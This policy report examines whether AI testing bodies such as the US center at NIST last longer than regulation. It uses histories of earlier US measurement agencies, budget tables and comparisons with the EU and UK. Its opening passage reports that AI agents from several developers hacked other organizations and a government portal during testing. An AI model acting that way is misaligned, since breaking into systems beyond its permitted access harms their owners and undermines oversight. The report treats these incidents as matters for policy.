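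Other incidents soon came to light, and ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records who revealed them. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked other organizations during testing. Google confirmed three similar hacks after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. The research lab Transluce reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to tell him. No public testing body seems to have discovered any of these incidents first.

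In the United States, the White House finished its confidential testing framework in August, and members of Congress held a hearing, wrote letters and pressed for the FRONTIER Act. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to put internal controls in place, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

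These steps gave the US center no role. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). He also planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the enterprise. When a reporter asked about regulation, he said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). By November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies, ABC News reported, but Trump had commissioned a study of AI's risks from his science advisers.

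By early December, no finding by the US center had led to a binding federal rule. The closest case, the June restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5, came before the attack, and the center's evaluations contributed little to it.

The accord is some evidence for delay, since it gave the White House and the companies an alternative to a law at a time of public alarm. But that alternative was self-policing, and public testing played little part in it. The study of AI's risks is closer to the older pattern, in which research took the place of rules. It is too early to reject the idea that measurement prepares the way for rules, because air pollution research took 15 years to lead to national standards, and less than five months had passed since the attack.

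Rugaber and colleagues quote the accord's statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Reagan's supporters also suggested that a decision on acid rain could come later, but their opponents made them identify the important gaps in knowledge and pay for research to fill them within ten years. Supporters of AI rules have not won similar terms. The US center's $10 million a year is less than the government spent on acid rain research in fiscal 1982, even before adjusting for inflation.

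## What do the budget histories of earlier US measurement bodies show?

Congress paid for acid rain research throughout the 1980s, even while its members fought over how to respond to the results. Other measurement bodies were treated worse. In 1953 a commerce secretary forced out the director of one. Between 1995 and 1997 Congress closed another, merged a third into a larger agency, and pressed two more into dropping work that had angered critics. The Congressional Budget Office has survived similar anger for half a century. These histories are evidence about why people attack bodies that can't give orders and what protects such bodies.

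### The Bureau of Standards and the battery additive

The closest precedent for the US center at NIST is NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, which also belonged to the Commerce Department. The armed forces were the Bureau's main funders in the early 1950s and supplied 80 percent of its budget in fiscal 1952, during the Korean War, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*. The Bureau also tested products to help the Post Office pursue mail fraud and the Federal Trade Commission pursue false advertising. In 1952 this testing cost about $25,000, or 0.05 percent of the budget. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the official history, describes how the testing nearly ended the director's career.

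Jess Ritchie, a businessman in Oakland, California, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said could revive dead car batteries. The Bureau had been testing battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that worked. AD-X2 was mostly sodium and magnesium sulfate, a mixture the Bureau had already found useless, but Ritchie had many satisfied customers and insisted his version was different. In 1952 the director, Allen Astin, agreed to a test based on a procedure Ritchie had proposed. Staff treated half the batteries with the powder, and only Astin knew which half. A panel that included Ritchie's own people then inspected plates from ten batteries and couldn't tell the treated ones from the rest. Ritchie rejected the result, complaining that the Bureau had changed a step in his procedure.

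The finding threatened Ritchie because the Post Office could act on it. On 24 February 1953 it began returning his mail to the senders marked "Fraudulent". President Eisenhower's new administration had promised to help business, and three days later the postmaster general suspended the order at the request of the commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks. One of Weeks's assistant secretaries then told the Bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives while the department studied the matter. On 24 March he told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. Weeks complained to a Senate committee that the Bureau's staff "discount entirely the play of the market place".

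Senator Homer Ferguson objected more precisely, suggesting to Astin that the Bureau could "regulate pretty well through the Post Office fraud order". Astin answered that the Post Office did the regulating. Both had a point, since the Bureau couldn't stop anyone's mail, but the Post Office probably wouldn't have stopped Ritchie's without the Bureau's tests.

A recent American Institute of Physics history calls scientists' reaction to the dismissal "fast, fierce, and effective". Scientific societies protested, newspapers covered the story, and as many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. The head of its weapons work warned that losing people in one area alone would set back the country's guided missile program. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to arrange a review Weeks wanted unless Astin stayed on in the meantime. Weeks gave way in April and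 reinstated Astin permanently in August. The Academy's committee later judged the Bureau's battery work excellent and AD-X2 without merit.

Astin's supporters saved his job as director but were less effective at protecting the tests that had got him into trouble. The postmaster general cancelled the fraud order for good before the Academy had reported, and in 1956 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint against Ritchie. The department had called its ban on distributing the Bureau's battery pamphlet a pause for study, but seems never to have lifted it. The Bureau eventually gave up testing commercial products. Like the pamphlet ban, the 2026 halt in the US center's public reports began as a pause, though nobody has traced it to one company's complaint.

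The Bureau's budget fell sharply in these years, but the battery affair can explain only part of the fall. Its direct appropriation dropped from $8.16 million in fiscal 1953 to $6.25 million in fiscal 1955, AIP reported at the time. A committee under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories found that the Bureau's basic programs had been shrinking since 1950, before Astin took over. The committee also recommended moving weapons work to the Defense Department. That transfer, which the official history attributes partly to the battery affair, took away 2,000 employees in September 1953 and more than half of a $50 million budget, according to NIST. The Bureau lost many of the people whose threat to resign had helped Astin, but it was freer to concentrate on measurement, and Congress gave it more money after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

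### The Office of Technology Assessment

Ritchie had an obvious grievance against the Bureau. No opponent of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had as much at stake, yet Congress closed the office.

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* traces the idea to disputes over supersonic aircraft and missile defense, and to rivalry between Congress and the executive branch. OTA wrote studies for congressional committees, which were its patrons, and its publications had no legal consequences. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. According to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995), OTA had a budget of $21.97 million and 190 employees in fiscal 1995 and produced about 50 publications a year.

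Congress closed OTA in 1995 more to save money than in response to any one finding, though some Republicans had resented its criticism of President Reagan's missile defense plans. Republicans had just won both chambers for the first time in 40 years and had promised to shrink Congress's own staff. Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative budget, according to AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995). Closing OTA would provide about a ninth of that cut. House Speaker Newt Gingrich "had to cut something", former congressman Robert Filner said in a paper from CSRL, and OTA "didn't have much political support".

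OTA had more support than Filner's remark implies. The House spending bill reached the floor with no money for the office, but members voted to move its functions to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million, after a fight that AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) called "very contentious". In the Senate, Ernest Hollings proposed an amendment to save the office, but senators set it aside by 54 votes to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). The amendment would have survived that vote if five senators had switched sides. A week later, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to end OTA.

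Congress never repealed the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), according to FAI's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. OTA's last appropriation, for fiscal 1996, paid to close it down. Its supporters have therefore needed only funding, not a new law, to revive it, but they have failed to get that funding for three decades. In 2007 the appropriations committees instead funded technology assessment at GAO, with a far smaller budget than OTA's, according to AIP's *Technology Assessment* (2007). The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* (2010) recorded another attempt. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million, Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported.

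The Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s work as a substitute for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) has made OTA harder to revive. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a new office that planned to grow from 49 analysts to 140, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Congress also ordered an outside study of the scientific advice it received, but the National Academy of Public Administration, which did the study, did not evaluate reopening OTA because Congress had spent years building up GAO's work.

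Codification would give the US center the one thing that OTA still has, but OTA's statute has paid for nobody's salary since 1996.

### The National Biological Survey

Like the US center today, the National Biological Survey had funding but no authorizing statute. Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt created it by order in 1993, moving research functions into it from several of his department's bureaus, according to USGS's *NBS Act of 1993*. A bill to authorize it did not advance after July 1994, according to ProPublica's *National Biological Survey Act of 1993*. The survey's backers were Babbitt, the environmental groups that defended it, and the wildlife researchers it employed.

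Its job was to record where plants and animals lived and how their numbers were changing, and it did not regulate anything. But under the Endangered Species Act, the government can restrict what people do with land where a protected species lives, and officials use population data when they decide whether to protect a species. Landowners could see how a count might lead to restrictions on their land, even though another agency would have to act on it first.

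The survey's opponents acted before it had produced any findings. In 1993 Representative Billy Tauzin, a Louisiana Democrat, led an attempt to attach a condition to government actions resulting from the survey's information, according to the League of Conservation Voters (LCV 1993). The House codification bill's limit on how governments may use a company's disclosures reflects a similar fear.

In June 1994 Representative Wayne Allard, a Colorado Republican, proposed eliminating the survey's $167 million in funding. The Democratic-controlled House rejected his proposal by 255 to 169, according to LCV's *A New Biological Survey* (1994). Republicans won the House that November. A month later Ruf (1994) wrote asking for help to save a wildlife research program that had spent 58 years in the Fish and Wildlife Service before it moved into the survey. He said the program was under threat because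 the survey was on the list of cuts in the Republicans' Contract with America, Congress had not authorized it, and people wrongly believed it existed to find endangered species and make trouble for landowners.

Babbitt's department renamed the survey the National Biological Service, but it still became part of the US Geological Survey in October 1996, according to a USGS chronology. Biologists kept collecting data there, so its end was milder than OTA's. The objections to the survey had changed little since the House rejected Allard's amendment in 1994, so the change in party control is the most likely reason that its opponents succeeded the second time.

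### The back-pain guideline

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) made enemies because of a finding. Congress created it in 1989, with little opposition, to study which medical treatments work, and it also sponsored guidelines to help doctors choose treatments. Researchers who depended on its grants were its natural supporters.

Jaggar (1995), in *Practice Guidelines*, testified for GAO that the agency spent roughly $6 million of its budget of about $163 million on guidelines. Panels of 15 to 20 clinicians and other experts wrote them, and the agency's officials took no part in the deliberations. Users praised the panels' thorough reviews of the evidence. But many doctors found the guidelines too long, and one said that a full guideline took about five hours to read.

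In December 1994 the agency published a guideline recommending against surgery for most uncomplicated cases of low back pain. A device maker had sued unsuccessfully to block its release, according to Meier's *New Effort Reopens a Medical Minefield*. An association of back surgeons then campaigned to end the agency's funding, according to a *Health Affairs* passage included in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*. Spine surgeons in Texas lobbied their state's members of Congress, according to Managed Care (1999).

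The surgeons had reason to fear the guideline, even though it was not binding and GAO found that doctors made little use of the agency's earliest guidelines. An insurer could cite the guideline when refusing to pay for an operation, and the agency could advise Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, on which treatments to cover.

The House voted in 1995 to remove the agency's funding, but a few Republican senators saved the agency. Accounts differ on the size of the cut it took. The article *Newtered* puts it at 21 percent of a $159 million budget, which would have left about $126 million. Managed Care says that Congress cut the budget in half, as does Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Undergoes Reconstructive Surgery*. The 21 percent figure is more credible because *Newtered* also gives the starting budget, which is close to GAO's figure.

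In April 1996 the agency announced that it would stop developing guidelines. Its administrator, Clifton Gaus, said the staff had consulted the people who used them. The budget cut and the threat of abolition explain the decision better than complaints about the guidelines' format, though those may have played a part. Nine months earlier the agency had been planning shorter and clearer guidelines, with no sign that it meant to stop producing them.

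The concession seems to have worked. In 1999 Congress renewed the agency with overwhelming support as the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), according to *AHCPR And The Changing Politics Of Health Services Research* (2003). The new name dropped the word "policy". Republicans controlled both chambers in 1995 and in 1999, so a change of party can't explain the agency's better reception. It may also have helped that by 1999 Congress no longer had a deficit to cut. The 2009 stimulus law gave the agency a one-time $700 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) Budget* (2026).

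The agency's good relations with Congress did not protect it from the president. The Trump administration proposed moving its functions into a new Office of Strategy for fiscal 2026, but Congress refused, according to Roll Call's *Nobody answers* (2026). Congress instead appropriated $345 million for the agency. Allen (2026) reported in *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* that by late July 2026 the agency had spent less than $15 million on grants and had issued no new ones for over a year. Some of the $345 million was for purposes other than grants, so comparing the two figures overstates how much the administration held back, but grants are the main way the agency pays for research.

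That month the agency also cancelled grants it had already awarded. Many recipients had been waiting indefinitely for their money, according to Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* (2026). Blumenthal (2026) and other senators said about 150 grantees were affected and accused the health department of refusing to carry out two years of appropriations laws. In its 2027 budget request, the department proposes cutting the agency's funding by a third and calls much of its research wasteful or duplicative. Senate appropriators still backed the agency in their 2027 bill, according to *Senate Appropriations Bill Supports AHRQ and USPSTF* (AcademyHealth, 2026). AcademyHealth, an organisation for health services researchers, had earlier estimated that more than 80 percent of the agency's staff had left within a year and not been replaced.

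The administration's stated reasons have little to do with back surgery, and AHRQ had stopped writing guidelines 30 years earlier. Giving up its most controversial work won over the opponents it had in 1995, but not the ones it acquired later. The case also suggests that an appropriation protects an agency less than it seemed to in the 1990s. OTA's supporters lost because they couldn't get money from Congress. Congress did fund AHRQ, but the agency's supporters couldn't make the administration spend the money.

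### Firearm research and budget estimates

The opponents of gun violence research at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were better organised than the spine surgeons. In the early 1990s the CDC's injury center funded studies that treated shootings as a public health problem, and its main supporters were public health researchers. One study, led by the physician Arthur Kellermann, found that keeping a gun at home was associated with a higher risk of homicide there. The finding had no legal effect, but supporters of gun control could cite it. The National Rifle Association and its allies in Congress campaigned to close the center.

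The same Congress that closed OTA kept the center open but added a rider (a condition in a spending law) barring it from using its money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress also shifted an amount equal to the center's previous spending on firearm research to other work.

The rider didn't forbid research, but officials couldn't be sure what would count as promotion, and an unwelcome finding had just led to a budget cut. They largely avoided the subject for two decades. When Congress eventually provided new money for firearm research, it left the rider in place. The rider's wording probably did more harm than the cut, because officials read it more broadly than the text required.

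The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has upset more powerful people than any of the other five bodies. Congress created it under a 1974 law to estimate what bills would cost. If a bill would exceed limits in the budget rules, a senator can object, and the bill then often needs 60 votes to proceed. The Senate and its budget committee apply the rules, but they rely heavily on CBO's estimates.

In 1994 CBO concluded that the premiums in President Clinton's health plan belonged in the federal budget, which helped opponents portray the plan as a government takeover. In 2017 CBO estimated that Republican bills to replace the Affordable Care Act would leave millions more people without health insurance. Some House Republicans then proposed abolishing the CBO division that writes cost estimates. The House rejected the proposal, although Republicans had a majority.

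CBO's survival suggests that a measurement body can last even when its results have consequences. Its estimates come closer to triggering action than anything OTA wrote, but members of both parties need an estimate for most important bills. A party that abolished the office would also have to rely on the White House's figures the next time it faced a president from the other party. OTA's reports were useful too, but a committee could pass a bill without one.

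### The six cases compared

The table describes each body at the time of the attack.

| Body | Link to a trigger | Organised group harmed | Users inside Congress | Form of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Standards | Strong: the Post Office could stop a seller's mail | One company and its distributors | Few for product tests | Director dismissed, pamphlet withdrawn | Director reinstated; product testing later ended |
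| Office of Technology Assessment | None | None | Committees, occasionally | Funding removed | Closed; statute still in force |
| National Biological Survey | Indirect: counts could support limits on land use | Landowners | Few | Attempts to restrict and defund it | Merged into the Geological Survey |
| AHCPR | Indirect: insurers and Medicare could use guidelines | Spine surgeons and a device maker | Few regular users | House vote to remove funding | Budget cut, guidelines ended, agency renamed |
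| CDC firearm research | None | Gun-rights groups | Few | Rider, money moved elsewhere | Little research for two decades, then new funding |
| Congressional Budget Office | Strong: estimates affect whether a bill breaks budget rules | Sponsors of costly bills, a changing group | Nearly every committee, constantly | Criticism, proposal to abolish a division | Survived intact |

A link to a trigger does not distinguish the bodies that survived from those that didn't. CBO has one of the strongest links in the table and has done best, while OTA had none and did worst. In the battery case, though, the attack came only after the Post Office stopped Ritchie's mail, so a trigger may help explain the timing of an attack but not its outcome.

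The presence of an organised opponent is a better guide to what a body loses. The Bureau, AHCPR and the CDC each had one, and each survived but gave up the work that had drawn the opposition. The Biological Survey lost its independence, but its staff kept collecting data. People with a specific grievance will often settle for a concession on it. Legislators looking for savings have no such reason to stop at trimming an office, because closing it saves more.

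Regular users seem to have protected the budget office. The Bureau had similar help in 1953 because the armed forces depended on its weapons scientists, who were threatening to leave, although hardly anyone in government depended on its battery tests. AHCPR fits this pattern less well, since only a few senators saved it and there is little sign that they used its research in their own work.

If AI testing followed this pattern, developers hurt by a bad result would be more likely to attack one kind of test than the whole center. They might ask the center to stop testing for loss of control while praising its work on cyberattacks. Closure would be more likely to come from a drive to cut spending, if few legislators needed the center's reports to do their jobs. Security agencies that used its results every week would give it some protection, as the armed forces did for the Bureau, but they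 would not necessarily want it to publish anything.

### The selection problem

Six cases can suggest a pattern, but they are a poor test of it, partly because historians and journalists write more about conflict than about bodies that measured something for 50 years without controversy. The table therefore over-represents bodies that were abolished or nearly abolished.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there were 60 measurement bodies, half of them with an organised opponent, and Congress attacked three in each half. The risk would be 10 percent with or without an opponent. But an attack by angry surgeons is more likely to be written about than a quiet budget cut. If a researcher heard about all three attacks that involved an opponent and only one of the others, three-quarters of the known cases would involve an opponent, and having one would wrongly appear to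 increase the risk.

Changes in party control also make these attacks harder to interpret. Members of the Congress elected in November 1994 attacked OTA, the Biological Survey, AHCPR and the CDC's firearm research. Weeks dismissed Astin two months after Republicans took control of the White House and both chambers. The five successful attacks therefore followed just two elections, and a new majority that wanted to cut government might have attacked some of these bodies whatever they had found. But CBO also survived the 1994 election, so the change of party can't explain everything.

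Comparisons within one agency's history are more reliable than comparisons between agencies, because more stays the same. The difference between AHCPR's treatment in 1995 and in 1999, under the same party, is the best evidence that giving up a disputed activity can save an agency. The Biological Survey survived in 1994 and was merged in 1996, which is the best evidence that party control matters.

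The entries in the table also depend on judgment. OTA worked only for Congress, but one could reasonably say it had many users there. Classifying their use as occasional makes OTA fit the pattern, but that choice is easy to make after learning that the office closed. With five columns and only six rows, the table could also fit a different pattern equally well. A fairer test would include every measurement body that existed before the 1994 election, even the unremarkable ones. Researchers would rate each body's opponents and users from documents written at the time before looking up what happened to it.

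## Does measurement last longer than regulation?

The answer depends on whether "lasting" means that an agency still exists or that it still does its work. The Office of Technology Assessment still exists in law but has no staff. The CDC's injury center stayed open but largely avoided firearm research, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality kept its appropriation but stopped issuing new grants.

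A measurement body can last in four senses. It can keep its legal existence, under a statute, an order or a department's decision; its budget, adjusted for inflation; its mandate, the range of subjects it may study; and its freedom to publish findings without permission from someone who might want to hide them. Regulations have rough equivalents, since a rule can stay on the books after the government stops paying inspectors, or come to cover fewer companies.

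### How long federal agencies live

Political scientists have mostly studied whether agencies continue to exist in law, and their answers differ widely. Herbert Kaufman started the debate in 1976 with *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He listed the organisations that existed inside the executive departments in 1923 and found that most were still there in 1973. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis followed agencies created after 1946 and found that more than half had ended by 1997.

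Much of the difference comes from how the two men chose their agencies. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1940 would not appear in Kaufman's count, because it didn't exist on either of his dates. His 1923 list also overrepresented agencies that had already proved durable. Suppose a government founds two agencies every year, one that will last five years and one that will last a hundred. After a century, a list of open agencies would include 100 of the long-lived kind and only five of the short-lived kind, even though the government founded equal numbers of each.

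Lewis's count is therefore the better guide to a young body such as the US center. He found that many agencies were closed for political reasons, and that the risk was greater when an agency's opponents gained power. Daniel Carpenter and Lewis later argued, in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), that politicians need time to find out whether an agency is failing, so the risk of closure rises in its early years and then falls. If they are right, the three-year-old US center may still be at an age when closure is more likely.

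In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied programs instead of agencies. They tracked cuts and closures among federal domestic programs established between 1971 and 2003. A program was more likely to lose money or end when the party balance in Congress had shifted since the Congress that created it. This suggests that a program with supporters in both parties should be safer, because an election then brings in fewer opponents. The US center has supporters in both parties, although Congress did not create it.

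None of these studies compares measurement with regulation directly. They mix bodies that give orders with bodies that only report, so their averages could hide a large difference in either direction. The comparison would also be hard because survival means different things for a rule and an organisation. A researcher would have to decide whether a weakened pollution limit or a renamed agency had survived. The US center has had three names in three years, which could be counted as two closures or none.

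### Permanent rules and annual money

A federal regulation stays in force until someone removes it, which usually requires the agency to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that will satisfy a court. A statute lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Officials who dislike a rule therefore have to work to end it, and they may fail, as the administration did when it tried to reverse EPA's finding on hazardous pollution from power plants.

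A measurement program ends unless someone acts to continue it. Congress approved NIST's funding for fiscal 2026 in January, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Federal Budget IQ. Despite this support, the approval came more than three months into the fiscal year and after a record government shutdown.

A funding gap can do more damage to measurement than to a rule. A factory's emission limit still applies when inspectors aren't working, but nobody can go back and record last month's prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics never published a consumer price index for October 2025 because the government shutdown had stopped its staff from collecting the data. AI testers who miss a model before its release can still examine it afterward, but that is too late for an early warning.

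Regulators also need annual funding, and a rule with no inspectors may restrain only the companies that would have behaved well anyway. But many companies will comply with an unenforced rule because the next administration might enforce it or an injured person might sue, whereas a testing body with no money produces nothing.

Executive orders have less protection than either. They don't need annual funding, but a new president can revoke one on the first day in office, without a proposal or a comment period.

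These differences all concern what happens after a policy exists. Testing bodies are easier to create than regulations. The Commerce Department opened the US center without a vote in Congress, whereas Congress has still not passed a binding law on frontier models. Comparing today's testing bodies with today's rules therefore leaves out the rules that opponents blocked.

### NIST's shrinking laboratories

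NIST's recent budgets show how a measurement agency can lose money for its own research while its total budget grows. The total rose by 60 percent between fiscal 2025 and 2026, but almost all the increase went to earmarks, which fund projects outside NIST chosen by individual members of Congress. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell slightly (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, March 2026 briefing).

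The table combines that briefing with a June briefing of the same title, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). All figures are in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House markup |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Earmarked projects | 303.0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Help for small manufacturers | 175.0 | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |
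| Buildings and other | 124.8 | 124.8 | 165.0 | 124.8 | 124.8 |
| **Total** | **1,460.0** | **1,157.0** | **1,847.1** | **854.0** | **1,299.8** |

Congress did protect the laboratories in 2026, cutting only $13.3 million after President Trump had asked for a $150 million cut, to $707.2 million. For 2027, the House markup gives the laboratories slightly less than the president requested but restores the $175 million program for small manufacturers that he wanted to abolish. That program supports a network of local centers, so many members have constituents who would notice its absence, whereas few voters would notice the loss of a calibration experiment.

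If prices rise by 3 percent a year, the House figure for 2027 would buy about 23 percent less laboratory work than NIST's 2024 budget did. The loss would be hard to see in staff numbers. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes cutting fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement, by a fifth while keeping all 886 positions. It would also cut quantum research by 32 percent and biotechnology by 35 percent without removing positions. The savings in those two fields would come from contracts, grants, supplies and equipment.

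AI is the only subject that would get an increase under the submission. NIST's AI funding would rise from $56 million to $73 million, or from about 7 percent of laboratory spending to 10 percent. The agency's funding seems to depend more on political interest in a subject than on any general commitment to measurement. That interest can be brief. Congress raised NIST's quantum funding from $62 million to $90 million in 2026, and a few months later the president proposed returning it to $62 million. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) wants to keep quantum funding at the 2026 level or higher, which would leave even less for the other laboratories.

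### The US center's budget

The US center gets a small share of this money. Congress has capped it at $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, but NIST lists the center's existing base as $11 million in its 2027 submission.

NIST doesn't explain the difference. Congress set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI work in 2026, and NIST reports an AI budget of $56 million, which is also exactly $1 million more than Congress's figure. So NIST may have added $1 million of its own general funds to the required minimum and given it to the center. The instruction doesn't clearly forbid this, because the $10 million limit applies to money within the $55 million.

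Sources also differ on the center's 2027 budget request. NIST's submission gives $27 million, while the June briefing by Gates and Szakal gives $28 million. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17 million, of which $16.053 million would expand the center and $0.947 million would cover higher costs across the AI program. The lower figure is the better one because the briefing seems to have counted both amounts as funding for the center.

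The next table assumes prices rise by 3 percent a year. NIST's cost adjustment for 2027 is smaller, about 1.7 percent, partly because the agency assumes federal employees will get no pay raise that year.

| Fiscal year | Amount for the center | Value at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---:|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | $10.0 million |
| 2025 | Up to $10 million | $9.7 million |
| 2026, limit set by Congress | Up to $10 million | $9.4 million |
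| 2026, base reported by NIST | $11 million | $10.4 million |
| 2027, president's request | $27 million | $24.7 million |
| 2027, House committee | Up to $15 million | $13.7 million |

The center's purchasing power has therefore stayed roughly the same since 2024, while developers have released many more models for it to test. The center also received a loan from a federal technology fund, but that money is temporary.

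The president's request would be a real expansion. About $11 million of the new money would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST would create 34 positions, including two for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations, and expects to fill the equivalent of 25 full-time jobs in the first year. The most senior technical staff would earn about $169,000. Pay and benefits would account for less than a third of the increase, and much of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and communications.

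The House committee's $15 million is more than the center has now, but the committee also told NIST to use part of it for grants on the security of AI chips and on verifying where the chips are. ITI had warned Congress in 2025 against proposals to track chips, so the House would be giving the center a subject on which its supporters disagree. The committee doesn't say how much the grants should cost. If they took $4 million, the center would have no more for testing than the amount NIST reports today.

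The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, on 12 November. The bill gives NIST $1.1 billion in total, but the summary doesn't give the center's share.

None of these proposals has become law. On 1 September the House approved a stopgap bill to fund the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). According to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Congress had not finished the full-year bills by the end of November and would most likely pass another stopgap. The White House reportedly suggested extending funding to 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February.

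The White House asked Congress to include exceptions for missile defense, wildfires and other purposes in the next stopgap spending bill. If the center doesn't get one, it could spend half of fiscal 2027 at its 2026 funding level, delaying the 34 positions without anyone having voted against the expansion.

Even a full appropriation doesn't guarantee spending. Congress gave NIST $51 million for AI in 2025, but NIST had committed only $38.2 million to specific uses by the end of the year. It planned to commit about $70 million in 2026, well above that year's $56 million, so much of the unspent money was probably just delayed. A year's delay still matters to people who test models that developers replace every few months.

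### Washington, Brussels and London

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the AI Safety Institute make a fairly even comparison because neither had a statute behind it, and President Trump could have ended both when he took office in January 2025. He revoked the order, including its reporting duty for developers, about 15 months after it was issued. He kept the institute, which developers work with voluntarily, and it is still open under a new name.

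The order's reporting requirement might have lasted longer as a regulation. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required the reports regularly, but it had not issued a final version when Biden left office. If it had, the new administration would have had to repeal the rule as well as the order. The result may therefore be better evidence about executive orders than about regulation.

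Older regulatory powers have outlasted both presidents. The export controls that the Commerce Department applied to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 existed before the institute opened. They have survived partly because they serve many purposes besides AI, so few people have reason to abolish them over a dispute about AI.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes both rules and testing, and its parts take effect on different dates. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, by more than a year. The Commission's powers to evaluate general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, as originally scheduled. At first sight, the testing provisions kept to their schedule better than the rules did.

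But the Commission can fine the companies it evaluates, and its testing powers are part of the regulation, so it isn't a measurement institution in the sense used here. The European case suggests that a legislature can delay duties on thousands of businesses while leaving a few large developers under supervision. We can learn little from it about whether a body without powers would have lasted longer.

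In Britain, the Labour government said in July 2024 that it would legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it has since delayed the bill. The UK institute, which a Conservative government founded in November 2023, kept testing under Labour. It reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025.

The delay also held up a change in the institute's status. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the legislation would make it a body at arm's length from ministers. Until Parliament acts, the institute remains part of a government department, and a minister could shrink it without a parliamentary vote. Its legal position is no stronger than that of the US center, although it has far more money.

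The institutes did better than the proposed rules in Washington and London, but they also faced less opposition. They placed few burdens on developers, who could refuse to take part. The reporting duty and the British bill both involved compulsion, so their opponents had more at stake. A testing body that could compel developers might have met the same resistance.

### The slow decline of official statistics

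Government statistics are probably the best guide to how measurement fares over the long term, since few people propose abolishing the census or the unemployment rate. The usual danger is a gradual loss of funding. The American Statistical Association warned in *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2024) that most of the main federal statistical agencies had lost purchasing power over roughly 15 years. If prices rise 3 percent a year, a budget held flat for ten years loses a quarter of its value without any legislator voting for a cut.

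The latest figures fit that pattern but cover too short a period to prove it. According to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), the House bill would hold the Census Bureau at $1,490.3 million, though the president asked for $2,011.5 million. It would also keep the Bureau of Justice Statistics at $33 million and give the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates gross domestic product, a 3.5 percent increase. The Senate committee would give the Census Bureau $1.9 billion to prepare for the 2030 count, so the bureau's budget may still rise.

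When a statistical agency's budget loses purchasing power, the loss eventually affects its data. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting prices in three cities because it lacked the resources, and it kept publishing the national inflation rate from a smaller sample. Most readers would not have noticed, because the figure appeared under the same name and on the same schedule.

A permanent statute doesn't protect the people who publish official figures from being fired. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth. It kept its legal duties and continued to release its monthly reports.

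Federal laws depend on the statistical agencies' numbers, which gives those agencies a protection that the US center lacks. Congress uses the census to divide seats in the House, and the government uses the price index to adjust pensions and tax brackets. Abolishing either would force Congress to rewrite many other laws. No federal law depends on the center's test results, so legislators could let the testing end without having to replace it.

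### The US center in December 2026

The scores below compare the center with its position in 2024, before the change of president. The scores are judgments, and someone who cares mostly about early warning would give the center higher scores than someone who wants an outside check on the companies.

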